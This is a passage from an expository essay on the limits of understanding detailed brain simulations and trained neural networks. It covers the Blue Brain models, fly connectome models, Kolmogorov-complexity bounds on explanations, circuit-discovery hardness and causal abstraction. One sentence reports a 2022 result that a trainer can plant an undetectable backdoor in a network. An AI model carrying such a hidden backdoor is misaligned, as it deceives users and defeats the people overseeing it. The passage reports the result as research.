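*Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* then examined which details of the reconstructed wiring mattered by comparing it with control networks that had the same size and probability of connection but lacked some of the biological constraints. The reconstruction contained many more cliques, groups of neurons in which every member connects to every other, than the controls. The detailed model had produced an abstract description, as Markram had hoped, but nobody has shown that a rat needs these cliques to sense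 a touch.

The project also produced a simpler version of the model. In 2016 Christian Rössert and colleagues replaced each branching neuron with a single point, corrected for where the synapses had been on the branches, and reported that the network kept much of its original activity. The simpler model needed less computing power, but it still had tens of thousands of neurons and millions of connections, so it was hardly easier for one person to explain to another.

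Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, but its researchers have continued to publish larger models. *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus* (Romani, Antonietti and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of a whole region of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 4.2 million neurons that succeeds the 2015 reconstruction.

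### Numbers that nobody has measured

All these models depend on quantities that their builders had to estimate. Erin McKiernan, a computational neuroscience researcher, listed many of them in Scientific American when the Human Brain Project began. For most neurons, nobody knows the complete set of proteins, where on the cell the ion channels sit, or how the proteins change with conditions. Experimenters also cannot test every possible connection, because a piece of tissue with 31,346 neurons contains about 491 million pairs.

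Modellers can partly answer this, because some of these numbers may not need to be exact. Gao and Ganguli mention models of the small circuits that generate rhythmic movements, in which very different ion channel strengths can produce similar behaviour. But a model may then reproduce the rhythm with the wrong channel strengths, and a researcher who uses it to simulate a drug that blocks one channel could get a badly misleading result. Agreement with normal behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the hidden parts are right, and modellers need to compare the effects of interventions too.

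Building the model can at least show people what they don't know. Levenstein and colleagues observe that mathematical and computational models force researchers to confront hidden assumptions in their theories. A modeller who has to enter a strength for every synapse cannot help noticing that nobody has measured most of them.

### A worm and a fly

There is still no simulation that reproduces the behaviour of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in general, though it ought to be the easiest animal to simulate. It has 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring diagram in 1986. The diagram came from electron microscope images, which show where neurons meet but not how strongly one affects another, or whether one excites or inhibits the other.

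In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals did not spread as the anatomy alone would predict, partly because a neuron can also release molecules that drift to cells it has no direct connection with. A simulation built only from the wiring diagram would miss those signals.

More recent modellers have therefore added other data. BAAIWorm, which a Beijing team published in 2024, combines detailed models of 136 neurons with a simulated body in a simulated fluid. The team adjusted the connections until the activity resembled recordings from real worms, and the simulated worm then moved towards an attractive target in a realistic zigzag. But the best-known simplification of the worm's behaviour came from filming real worms rather than from a simulation. In 2008 Greg Stephens and colleagues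 found that mixtures of four basic shapes account for about 95 percent of the variation in the posture of crawling worms.

The fruit fly has far more neurons, yet modellers have had more success with it. In October 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In the same month, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole brain based on that wiring. They gave all the neurons the same simple electrical properties, so that the neurons differed only in their connections and in whether they excited or inhibited others. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, it predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. They tested predictions by using light to activate particular neurons in living flies, and many of the predictions were correct.

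The model also helped Shiu and colleagues find simpler explanations. When they activated the neurons that detect touch on the antennae, activity spread to a small set of neurons that make the fly groom its antennae. A biologist can draw that circuit on a page and teach it to a student, but could not have read it directly from a diagram of 139,000 neurons. A large model therefore did lead to a communicable theory here. Even so, the model was far from including every measurable detail, since it had nearly all the wiring but almost nothing about the individual cells.

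Another way to set unmeasured numbers is to train the model on a task. Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues built a network with the measured connections among 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system. They then set the unknown synapse strengths and cell properties by training the network to detect motion, as engineers train artificial networks. The trained model's neurons behaved like real ones in comparisons with 26 earlier studies, although nobody had trained it on recordings of neural activity. The wiring and the task together evidently narrowed the possible values a good deal. But this method requires researchers to know what the circuit is for, which is much clearer for motion detection than for most of the brain.

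### Larger models of mouse cortex

In November 2025 researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions announced a simulation of the entire mouse cortex. It had nearly 10 million neurons with branches and ion channels, connected by 26 billion synapses, and ran on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The team showed that a computer can run a model of this size and detail, but did not show that the model could recognise an object or guide a movement. Nobody has yet drawn a simpler theory from it.

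The number of neurons in a simulation is a poor guide to how much detail it contains. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* recounts that Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman simulated a whole cortex with 22 basic types of neuron, but with simplified branches and fewer synapses than a real one. They took the long-range wiring from scans of human brains and the local wiring from the visual cortex of cats. The model produced rhythms like those in human brains, but it was extremely sensitive to its starting conditions, so a tiny error in them would soon grow. If real brains are like this, even a nearly perfect copy could not predict every spike for long, and researchers would have to compare broader patterns of activity.

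An earlier model from the Allen Institute gives better evidence about which details matter. In 2020 Yazan Billeh, Anton Arkhipov and colleagues built a model of the mouse's visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons, in two versions with identical connections. The neurons had branches and ion channels in one version and were simple points in the other. The two versions produced similar distributions of firing rates for the questions the team studied, so researchers can use the simpler one for those questions. They can't use it to study how signals combine on a branch. The comparison supports a modest version of Markram's argument, since the team needed a detailed model to show that the simple one was good enough.

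### Networks that predict neural activity

Some of the best predictions of neural activity come from networks that researchers trained rather than assembled from measured parts. Cao and Yamins describe how researchers build a network with about as many layers as the monkey's visual pathway has areas, train it to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and then compare it with neural recordings. The network's late layers best predict activity in a late visual area, and its middle layers do so for an intermediate one. The network also makes many of the same mistakes as monkeys and people, though researchers trained it only to be accurate. When Cao and Yamins wrote, these networks predicted neural activity in every measured area of the pathway far better than any other model.

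Before this, neuroscientists had failed for years to find simple formulas for the later visual areas. By about 2010 some suspected that the standard abstractions were too simple and needed to include feedback connections, more complicated neurons or the exact timing of spikes. The new networks made substantial progress without these additions, so missing detail was not the main obstacle in this case. However, the networks still leave a large part of the neurons' activity unexplained.

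Cao and Yamins conclude that the networks can count as mechanistic models because, at a suitable level of description, their layers correspond to brain areas and their units to neurons. Others are not convinced. According to *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, those who think the networks explain vision can accept that the explanation is incomplete and that nobody needs to understand every detail of the model. However, Chirimuuta thinks that scientists used to understand nature by comparing it with machines they had made and understood, and now compare the brain with artificial networks that their makers do not understand well.

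Cao and Yamins agree that accurate prediction is not enough. One research team trained a seven-layer network to imitate a detailed computer model of a single neuron from the cortex. The network predicted the cell's output very well, but its seven layers don't correspond to parts of the cell, so Cao and Yamins deny that it explains anything about how the cell works. The result also shows how much the usual formula leaves out, since it took a network of many simple units to imitate one real neuron closely. Cao and Yamins say much the same about networks that predict how proteins fold, whose layers don't correspond to anything in the folding process.

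Large language models raise this question for human language. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, apply Cao and Yamins's criteria and judge that current language models do not meet them. But they argue that a model can still show what is possible even if its parts do not match those of the real system. Their example from social science is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of token are placed on a grid. A token moves only if fewer than about a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, yet the two kinds end up in separate areas. The model shows that segregation does not require strong prejudice, though it does not explain how any actual city became segregated. Similarly, if a language model learns grammar without built-in rules, that counts against the claim that such learning is impossible. It is weaker evidence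 about children, because language models learn from thousands of times more words than a child hears.

### When the model is as hard to understand as the brain

As a model becomes more complete, it also becomes harder to understand, until it is as puzzling as the thing it represents. In 1971 John Dutton and William Starbuck named this problem Bonini's paradox, after Charles Bonini, who had built a computer simulation of a business firm. Gao and Ganguli make a similar point about brains with their test of whether people can predict a system's behaviour without running the simulation.

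Supporters of detailed models reply that a simulation is still much easier to study than a brain, because researchers can stop it, copy it, read every value and repeat any experiment. This is true, but researchers can already do all of this with artificial neural networks and still struggle to understand them.

McKiernan doubted in particular that researchers would learn much by removing parts one at a time. If either of two parts is enough to keep a rhythm going, removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tries each in turn will wrongly conclude that neither matters. She has to remove both together to see their effect. A model with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs to test and about 166 million groups of three. Computers can run many more such tests than experimenters can on animals, but not nearly enough for models with millions of neurons, so researchers still need a theory to choose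 which combinations to try. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording met a related difficulty when they removed transistors one by one from a simulated microprocessor.

In 2014 Chris Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo raised another objection, arguing that builders of large brain models should tie them closely to behaviour and be able to vary the amount of detail. They worried about projects that settle on one "correct" level of detail and expect interesting behaviour to emerge from it. Without a behaviour to explain, nobody can say which details are relevant, as Craver and Kaplan's definition also implies. Eliasmith had helped to build an alternative called Spaun, which had 2.5 million simplified neurons and performed eight tasks, including remembering a list of digits and writing it out with a simulated arm. Like people, it remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

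Markram's supporters could answer that a piece of tissue has properties worth explaining even if it has no behaviour. For example, doctors would like to know how a seizure starts, and the rat model's switch between waves and irregular firing is a phenomenon of this kind. But this answer works only if researchers choose such a phenomenon and use the model to find out what produces it.

Astrophysicists have used a detailed simulation to find a simple explanation. De Regt and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation of a massive black hole tearing a star apart. Astronomers wanted to know why these events sometimes give off visible and ultraviolet light. In the simulation, a bubble of gas formed around the debris, and its surface was at the right temperature to emit both. People can understand this explanation without running the simulation. But the astrophysicists had an advantage over people who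 simulate brains, because they already knew the laws that govern gas and gravity and exactly which signal they were trying to explain.

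## Mathematical limits on short and exact explanations

Lillicrap and Kording thought it might be impossible to understand a network trained on a complex task, and suggested looking for ways to prove it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have since proved some results of this kind, and some older theorems are also relevant. These results concern how long an exact description must be, how much work it takes to use one, and how hard it is to find the parts of a system that matter.

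### Counting descriptions

A hypothetical box has 20 switches and a lamp, and each setting of the switches always turns the lamp on or always turns it off. The switches have 2^20 settings, or 1,048,576, so a table with one bit per setting describes the box completely in about 131 kilobytes. Some boxes like this can be described completely in one sentence. For example, the lamp might be on exactly when an odd number of switches are up, a rule known as parity.

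Most boxes have no such rule. Each of the 1,048,576 entries can be on or off, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible tables. A program that is at least 1 percent shorter than the table it describes can have at most about 1,038,000 bits. Each program describes at most one table, so programs this short can describe less than one in 2^10,000 of the possible tables. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), which measures the complexity of explanations by Kolmogorov complexity, also counts the programs up to a given length.

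Little follows from the count about any particular trained network, because nobody picks a network at random from all possible tables. If a network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each reproduces the lamp's behaviour, its weights take up 16,000 bits, less than 2 percent of the table, so the box must be one of the rare ones with a short description. Language models are a more extreme case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there are about 10^94 possible texts of only 20 pieces, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a file of a few gigabytes fixes the model's response to every one of them. The weights already compress the behaviour enormously, and people want to know how much further they could compress it.

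### Why nobody can prove that a description is the shortest

Anyone who finds a shorter description can prove that it works by running it and checking that it produces the same output. Proving that no shorter one exists is much harder. In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that this can be proved from any fixed set of axioms only for descriptions up to a limited length.

His argument uses a program that searches for proofs. Suppose mathematicians have fixed their axioms and rules, and that these never lead to a false statement. A computer can then list every valid proof until it finds one showing that some particular string has no description shorter than a million bits, then print that string and stop. The program needs the rules for checking proofs and the number one million, which might take 10,000 bytes, or 80,000 bits. If it ever stopped, it would itself be an 80,000-bit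 description of a string proven to have no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. So no such proof exists for any particular string, even though counting shows that nearly every string of two million bits has no description that short.

Stronger axioms raise the limit only a little, by at most roughly their own length. A network with billions of weights is far above any limit that mathematicians are likely to reach this way. Researchers could fail for decades to find a much shorter exact description of the network and still have no proof that none exists. They can make progress only by finding shorter descriptions.

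People can prove that a description is the shortest possible if they restrict its form. One such form is a decision tree, a chart that checks one switch at a time until it reaches an answer. A decision tree for parity, which is whether the number of switches turned on is odd or even, must check all 20 switches on every path because flipping any one of them changes the answer. The tree therefore has 1,048,576 endpoints, but a one-line program computes the same thing. So a network with no small decision tree may still have a short description of another kind.

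### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold: an AI system works in a complex environment, it performs well there, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful to the system's behaviour. This general result avoids the difficulty of proving anything about one particular network.

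The measure of performance here is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability that the system gave to the correct output. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8, and its logarithm to base 2 is 3 bits. A lower score is better, and a system that is always certain and right scores 0 bits.

Under this definition, an explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, to any desired precision, the probability that the system produces any given output. A unique serial number for each system would fail this test, even though it would tell the systems apart. The definition can also cover a network's internal workings if we count its activations as part of the output.

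Suzuki and Wang rely on the fact that an interpretable explanation has to be short, without trying to define interpretability. If no faithful explanation is short, none is interpretable. A long but regular text, such as a million repetitions of "01", is no exception, because a line of code can replace it.

Finally, they measure the complexity of the environment by C(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output Y when given the input X. Write Q(Y|X) for the probability that the system gives to Y, and E for the length of the explanation in bits. Leaving out a constant and some logarithmic terms, their inequality is

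average of −log Q(Y|X) + average of E ≥ average of C(Y|X)

Here the explanation only has to cover the system's behaviour on one input, X. An explanation that covers every input must be at least as long, up to a constant.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the correct output. For example, a system might forecast sun with probability 1/2, cloud with probability 1/4, and rain and snow with probability 1/8 each. Someone who knows these probabilities can record the weather as 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. The length of each code equals the logarithm of the perplexity, from 1 bit for sun to 3 bits for snow. Suzuki and Wang use a standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, which works for any computable probabilities and makes each code at most 4 bits longer than that logarithm.

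A completely faithful explanation supplies the probabilities, so the explanation, the code for the correct output and a fixed decoding program are enough to reproduce that output. Together they form a program that produces Y from X, which cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. The terms left out of the inequality account for the length of the decoder and of a marker showing where the explanation ends and the code begins.

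### How long the explanation has to be

Suzuki and Wang do not calculate the bound for any real system, and they see little hope of calculating the complexity of a real environment. However, C(Y|X) is never much larger than the length of the output, because a program can always print the output in full. A 500-word answer has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, so the inequality cannot require an explanation longer than about 3,000 characters, which a person can read in a few minutes. The inequality alone therefore does not show that faithful explanations are too long for people.

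The bound also shrinks when the outputs are unpredictable. If the correct output is a record of 100 coin tosses, nearly every record has a complexity of about 100 bits. But even the best system can only give each record a probability of 1/2^100, so the logarithm of its perplexity is also 100 bits. This leaves no gap for the explanation to cover, and "the coin is fair" is a complete explanation. Ordinary writing is also partly unpredictable, since there are many good ways to word an answer.

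Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this problem and point out that their inequality would put no limit on the explanation if they replaced complexity with entropy, which measures average unpredictability. To show that the two can differ by any amount, they describe an environment where the correct output is always the same long, patternless string. A system that always outputs this string has zero entropy, but its explanation has to contain the whole string. The example is valid but odd, because most people would feel that they understood a machine that always prints the same thing.

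The inequality becomes much stronger when applied to many questions at once. Suzuki and Wang do not take this step, but their proof allows it. Suppose a system can give the seven-digit telephone numbers of a million people, and the telephone company assigned those numbers at random. A single number takes about 23 bits, so the inequality for one name requires at most a tiny explanation. But if the list of a million names is one input and the list of their numbers is one output, that output almost certainly has no description much shorter than 23 million bits. The system gives the whole list with certainty, so a faithful explanation of the system needs about 23 million bits, or nearly 3 megabytes.

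This is Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons, but with a proof. They say people appear to know more than a megabyte of information about their own language alone. Suzuki and Wang note that the world record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, which is at most 233,000 bits. A megabyte is more than 30 times as much. If the estimate is right and the information has no shorter form, nobody could memorise a complete explanation of a system that knows a language as well as a person does.

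At the other extreme, the model's own weights and code are a completely faithful explanation. A model with 7 billion weights, which Suzuki and Wang call extremely small by the standards of 2026, takes up 28 billion bits (3.5 gigabytes) even with each weight rounded to 4 bits. Reading that much would take about seven years, day and night, at the speed they assume. The shortest faithful explanation of such a model could be much smaller, but its size may lie anywhere between about a megabyte and a few gigabytes.

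Suzuki and Wang suspect that no short program can do what large language models do, because programs generated text poorly until the models became large. They call this a hypothesis and say that only further experience with AI is likely to support it. The history counts in its favour, but people have been trying to write programs that generate text for only a few decades.

An exact explanation may also not be worth its extra length. Suppose a simple rule gives the probability of every possible output, and we then make one long, patternless string very slightly more likely and another output less likely by the same amount. Any exact description of the new probabilities must in effect contain the string, because someone who had the description could find the string by searching for where the probabilities depart from the rule. Yet a system that kept to the simple rule would perform almost equally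 well. Suzuki and Wang prove that exactness can add any amount of length to a description, even when the loss in performance from ignoring the change is arbitrarily small. A trained network may well contain many such details, left over from its random starting values, which an exact explanation has to reproduce although nobody needs them.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should stop aiming for complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for a given use. If weaker performance is acceptable, people can also replace the system with a simpler one they can fully explain. They want governments and companies to base their AI rules on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. This is sensible advice, but the theorem concerns only perfect faithfulness. It does not show how long an explanation that is right 99 percent of the time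 would have to be, and Suzuki and Wang leave the study of partly faithful explanations to future work.

### Short rules that take a long time to run

A short description may be of little use if it takes too long to apply. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied rules that colour a row of cells black or white on the basis of the row above. Under one of them, Rule 30, each cell's colour depends on the three nearest cells in the row above. If the middle or right one is black, the cell takes the opposite colour to the left one. Otherwise, it takes the same colour as the left one. When the first row has a single black cell, the column containing that cell runs black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues without any obvious pattern. The rule is simple enough for a child to apply, but people have found the column's millionth colour by filling in the rows before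 it.

Wolfram used the term computational irreducibility for cases in which no method reaches the result with much less work than following every step. Some short rules do have a shortcut. For example, if a cell turns black whenever exactly one of its two neighbours was black, the cells form neat triangles, and anyone can work out a cell in the millionth row directly from the 20 or so binary digits of its position. A beginner could not tell from the wording of the two rules which one has the shortcut. Wolfram conjectured that Rule 30 has none, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that nobody can speed up programs for some other problems by very much.

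In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, published a measure of this kind of difficulty, which he named logical depth. An object's logical depth is the running time of the fastest program that produces it, counting only programs that are not much longer than the shortest. A record of coin tosses has little depth, because its shortest program just prints it. Bennett's example of a deeper object is a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the laws of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its user from having to calculate the later positions.

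The weights of AlphaGo Zero are rather like Bennett's table. They have a short description, which consists of the training code and its random choices, but someone who has only that description must repeat all of the training to learn what the program would play. The weights are logically deep if no program of similar length produces them much faster.

A typical language model uses each weight about once for every piece of text it produces. That is far too much arithmetic to follow by hand, so even people who had the weights would need a shortcut. Suzuki and Wang's theorem does not account for running time. They suggest running time as a subject for future work, noting that current designs reuse the same weights many times.

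People who want the answer for one input can let a computer run the model. They need a shortcut mainly for questions about all inputs, such as whether any text would make a model reveal a password. A million runs can settle such a question for the box with 20 switches, but nobody can run a language model on 10^94 texts. An account of the model's parts might settle the question for a language model, if researchers can find the parts that matter.

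### Searching for circuits

Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, asked how many experiments this kind of search would take in a brain under ideal conditions. The hypothetical experimenters study one animal doing one task, such as recognising an odour. They have the animal's complete wiring diagram, and can watch all its neurons and stimulate or silence any group of them. After each experiment, they note whether the animal did the task correctly.

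Suppose an animal has only five neurons, and can do a task if A and B are both active or if C, D and E all are. Ramaswamy calls a group of neurons a degenerate circuit if the animal can still do the task when all the others are silent. The smallest such circuit here consists of A and B. He calls a group vital if every degenerate circuit includes at least one of its members, so that silencing the group stops the animal from doing the task. No single neuron is vital in this animal, but A and C together are. An experimenter can find these groups by testing all 32 combinations of active and silent neurons. For a roundworm's 302 neurons, there are about 10^91 combinations.

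A search can be fast even when there are many possibilities. Ramaswamy gives the example of map software, which finds the shortest route between two places without trying every route. He therefore had to show that no similar method works for neurons. He posed six questions, which include finding the smallest degenerate circuit and finding a vital group of a given size from which no neuron can be spared. He proved that a method that always answered any one of them quickly could also be used to solve every NP-complete problem quickly. Computers can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a fast way to find solutions in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

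A puzzle about guarding streets can be turned into a question about neurons. A town wants to know whether 50 guards, posted at street corners, are enough to put a guard on at least one end of every street. A matching circuit has one neuron for each corner, and the behaviour occurs whenever both neurons at the ends of some street are active. To stop the behaviour, an experimenter has to silence at least one of the two neurons for every street. The smallest vital group therefore has as many neurons as the town needs guards, so finding that group would also show whether 50 guards are enough.

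Ramaswamy concludes that the number of experiments must in general grow exponentially with the number of neurons. That conclusion strictly requires a stronger assumption than his, one that many computer scientists also accept. His assumption rules out only methods whose workload grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons, such as its square or cube.

Even those methods would take too long in a living animal. Ramaswamy points out that most animals of interest have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives. A person has about 86 billion neurons and lives for about 2.5 billion seconds, so an experimenter testing one neuron per second could not test them all in a lifetime. A simulation removes this limit, because researchers can run many copies at high speed. But Ramaswamy shows that his main result holds even for an exact simulation that people can manipulate at will. This strengthens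 McKiernan's doubts about removing parts from a simulation to find out which ones matter.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the same difficulty in artificial networks. Many researchers hope that a network carries out each ability with a small circuit. Adolfi and colleagues examined how hard it is to find such circuits by any method, and showed that several basic versions of the search are infeasible in general, even for simple networks in which people can observe and alter everything.

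Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, report a proof that no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit even nearly as small as the smallest one. They relate it to the dispute over whether to study the mind through its physical parts or through its functions. The result is a problem for researchers who start with the parts, but those who start with functions also have to search. They must think of an algorithm the network might be using and then find where in the network it happens, and nobody has shown that this is easier in general.

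Researchers can test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient on the inputs they try. But the definition in *Unboxing the Black Box* requires the circuit to be the smallest, and these results mean that researchers cannot in general be sure it is.

### Worst cases and real networks

All these results concern the worst case. They show that no fast method works for every possible network, but one could still work for nearly all the networks people care about. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is also at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, yet by 2006 mathematicians had found a tour through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. They could do this because practical problems often have a structure that a program can use. Training may give networks a similar structure, though nobody has proved that it does.

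Ramaswamy is less optimistic. The circuits in his proof are rather simple, and he expects circuits that do more complex things to be at least as hard to understand. His worry is reasonable, but a proof about circuits built to encode a difficult puzzle is weak evidence about circuits that evolved to recognise an odour. People can also make hard cases on purpose, though. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone who trains a network can hide a backdoor in it, a secret way to change its answers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast test that only runs the network on inputs can detect the backdoor.

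Ramaswamy suggests two ways forward, and one is to ask easier questions. For example, experimenters could look for what he calls a quasi-minimal degenerate circuit, which is sufficient for the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would make it insufficient. To find one, an experimenter could list all the neurons in any order. The animal does the task with all of them active and fails with none active, so at some point in the list, activating one more neuron restores the behaviour. The experimenter can find such a point by repeatedly halving the section of the list that contains it. Ramaswamy calculates that about 40 experiments would be enough for a brain with a hundred billion neurons. But the circuit might include billions of neurons that play no part in the task, so it could be almost useless to a neuroscientist. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses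 a related problem in artificial networks, how to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

He also suggests working out which special features real circuits have and designing searches that exploit them. He expects this to be harder but perhaps more fruitful. A division into modules would be especially helpful. A single tangle of 200 neurons has about 10^60 combinations to consider, but this falls to about 10 million if the neurons form ten separate modules of 20 and researchers can test each module on its own.

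## When a simpler description of a system is accurate

A short description that leaves out nearly everything about a system may still be accurate about what people want to know, even if every exact explanation is too long for them. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. An exact record of their motion would need six numbers for each molecule, three for position and three for velocity. Yet an engineer who knows only the temperature and pressure can work out that warming the air from 27 to 57 degrees Celsius at constant pressure will expand it by a tenth.

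### What makes a gas easy to describe

The molecules of a pure gas are interchangeable. If two nitrogen molecules traded places and velocities, the gas would behave exactly as before, so a physicist needs to know how many molecules move at each speed but not which ones. There are also so many molecules that chance differences cancel out. If a bottle held 100 molecules, its left half would often contain 45 or 55 of them, but in a litre of air the typical departure from an even split is less than one part in 100 billion. Each molecule also collides billions of times a second, and after a few collisions its direction has almost nothing to do with its earlier direction. A bottle of air that was in an oven yesterday therefore behaves like any other bottle at the same temperature and pressure.

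Having many parts makes a system simple to describe only if the differences between those parts average out. Brains have many cells, but Lillicrap and Kording point out that each cell may be unique and may carry a memory that effectively goes back to the animal's birth. An old man, for example, may still know a telephone number he learned when he was six. Trained networks have the same problem, because each weight has its own value and retains the effects of training.

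Some systems that are unlike a gas also have short descriptions. The memory cells in a computer are not interchangeable, and some hold their contents for years. Yet someone who knows that the computer is sorting a list can predict the result without knowing any of its voltages. The circuits treat every voltage within a wide range as a 1, so small differences disappear at each step instead of building up. Engineers designed computers to work this way, but nobody did the same for brains or trained networks.

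Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that high noise could make brains easier to understand than artificial networks. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that a noisy brain cannot depend on tiny differences that the noise would wipe out, so whatever it does reliably must rest on coarser patterns.

### Models with many parameters, few of which matter

Researchers can measure how much of a model's detail affects its predictions. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, review research on models with many parameters, which are adjustable numbers such as the speed of a chemical reaction. In many of these models, a few combinations of parameters control the behaviour, and the rest can vary enormously with little effect. Physicists call such models sloppy.

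For example, a room might have two heaters and two thermometers, with each kilowatt from a heater warming the nearer thermometer by 1.02 degrees and the farther one by 0.98. Turning both heaters up by a kilowatt raises both readings by 2 degrees. Turning one up and the other down by a kilowatt raises one reading by 0.04 degrees and lowers the other by 0.04. The model has two parameters, but predicting the temperature requires only their sum.

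To find such combinations in a larger model, researchers calculate its Fisher information matrix. When the measurement errors are simple and independent, each entry is

F_ij = sum over k of (1/σ_k²) × (∂y_k/∂θ_i) × (∂y_k/∂θ_j)

where y_k is one of the model's predictions, σ_k is the typical error in measuring it, and θ_i and θ_j are two of the parameters. The matrix's eigenvectors are the combinations of parameters that affect the predictions independently of one another, and its eigenvalues show how strongly. If the thermometers have errors of about one degree, the eigenvalue is 4 for raising both heaters together and 0.0016 for shifting heat from one to the other, a ratio of 2,500. Researchers call the combinations with large eigenvalues stiff and those with small ones sloppy. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) gives a rough rule that a model is sloppy if its smallest eigenvalue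 is less than about a thousandth of its largest.

The same measurement also helps explain why short theories work in physics. Suppose a particle moves one step left or right every second, with equal chances. Another particle stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two steps left or right, also with equal chances. An observer could tell them apart within seconds. But after 10,000 seconds, each is typically about 100 steps from where it started, and the probabilities of finding it at various distances are almost the same for both. Only the average squared length of a jump still matters, and it is 1 for both particles. A particle that kept switching between the two rules would spread out in the same way, so the jumps don't all have to follow the same rule.

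*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) makes this comparison with the Fisher information matrix. It concludes that the large-scale theories of physics work because of the same ranking of parameters that makes complicated models in other sciences predictive. If this is right, a system without interchangeable parts can be simple in the same way as the gas. Transtrum and colleagues go further and suggest that people can understand a complicated world because simple theories are hidden inside complicated processes.

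They also describe a way to extract those theories. Researchers push the least important combination of parameters to an extreme, for example by treating a very fast reaction as instantaneous, until one parameter drops out. They then adjust the remaining parameters and repeat. In 2014 Mark Transtrum and Peng Qiu used this method to reduce a model of a signalling pathway in cells from 48 parameters to 12.

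Not every model is sloppy. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) compared several models of tumour growth and found one parameter combination with a very small eigenvalue in one model, two in another, and none in the rest. People can still measure a combination with a small eigenvalue if their instruments are precise enough. With thermometers accurate to a thousandth of a degree, they could work out how the heat was divided. The eigenvalues also depend on how people express the parameters, so researchers often compare percentage changes. *Causal Geometry* (2020) links that choice to how precisely someone can set each parameter.

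Sloppiness only partly answers Lillicrap and Kording. In 2016 Levent Sagun and colleagues examined a closely related matrix for small trained networks and found that most of its eigenvalues were near zero, so many changes to the weights made almost no difference. But what remains can still be far too much for a person to understand, such as the about 100,000 numbers left in a compressed image-recognising network. Each stiff combination may also mix weights from all over the network and correspond to nothing anyone has a word for. And far more combinations may matter to someone who wants to predict what a network will say about thousands of unrelated things.

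### Intervening and simplifying in either order

A network's users may also want to know what procedure it follows, which they cannot learn from a list of important parameters. Computer scientists and philosophers have developed a test, called causal abstraction, for whether a simple model accurately describes the procedure a complex system follows. The model passes if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the system.

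One test of a simpler description is whether changing the detailed system and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then making the change. The gas law passes this test. Suppose a physicist has a simulation of every molecule in a sealed bottle. She multiplies every speed by about 1.41, which doubles the temperature in kelvin, and then calculates the new pressure from the molecules' impacts on the walls. Her colleague, who has only the gas law, doubles the temperature in his equation and gets the same pressure she does, twice the original.

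The general definition has four parts:

1. The low-level model lists the detailed variables and the rule that sets each one. For a neural network, these are the activations and the arithmetic that produces them.
2. The high-level model does the same for a much smaller number of variables, such as the steps of an algorithm.
3. A map specifies which low-level variables correspond to each high-level variable, and which of their values count as which high-level value. It also translates each intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.
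4. Intervening on the network and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map first and then intervening on the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the last requirement as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the low-level model, H is the high-level model and i is an intervention on L. "Run" means completing the computation. The map consists of τ, which translates the values, and ω, which translates the intervention.

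The map can discard a lot of information. In a small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe, two neurons compare the numbers x and y. One outputs x − y and the other outputs y − x, with negative results set to zero. Together, the outputs show how far apart x and y are, but the algorithm uses only whether x and y are equal. The map therefore labels the two outputs "same" if they match and "different" otherwise.

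### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the test with a hypothetical network that adds three digits. A person might add the first two and then add the third. The researchers hypothesize that the network does the same, and that a particular group of its neurons holds the sum of the first two digits.

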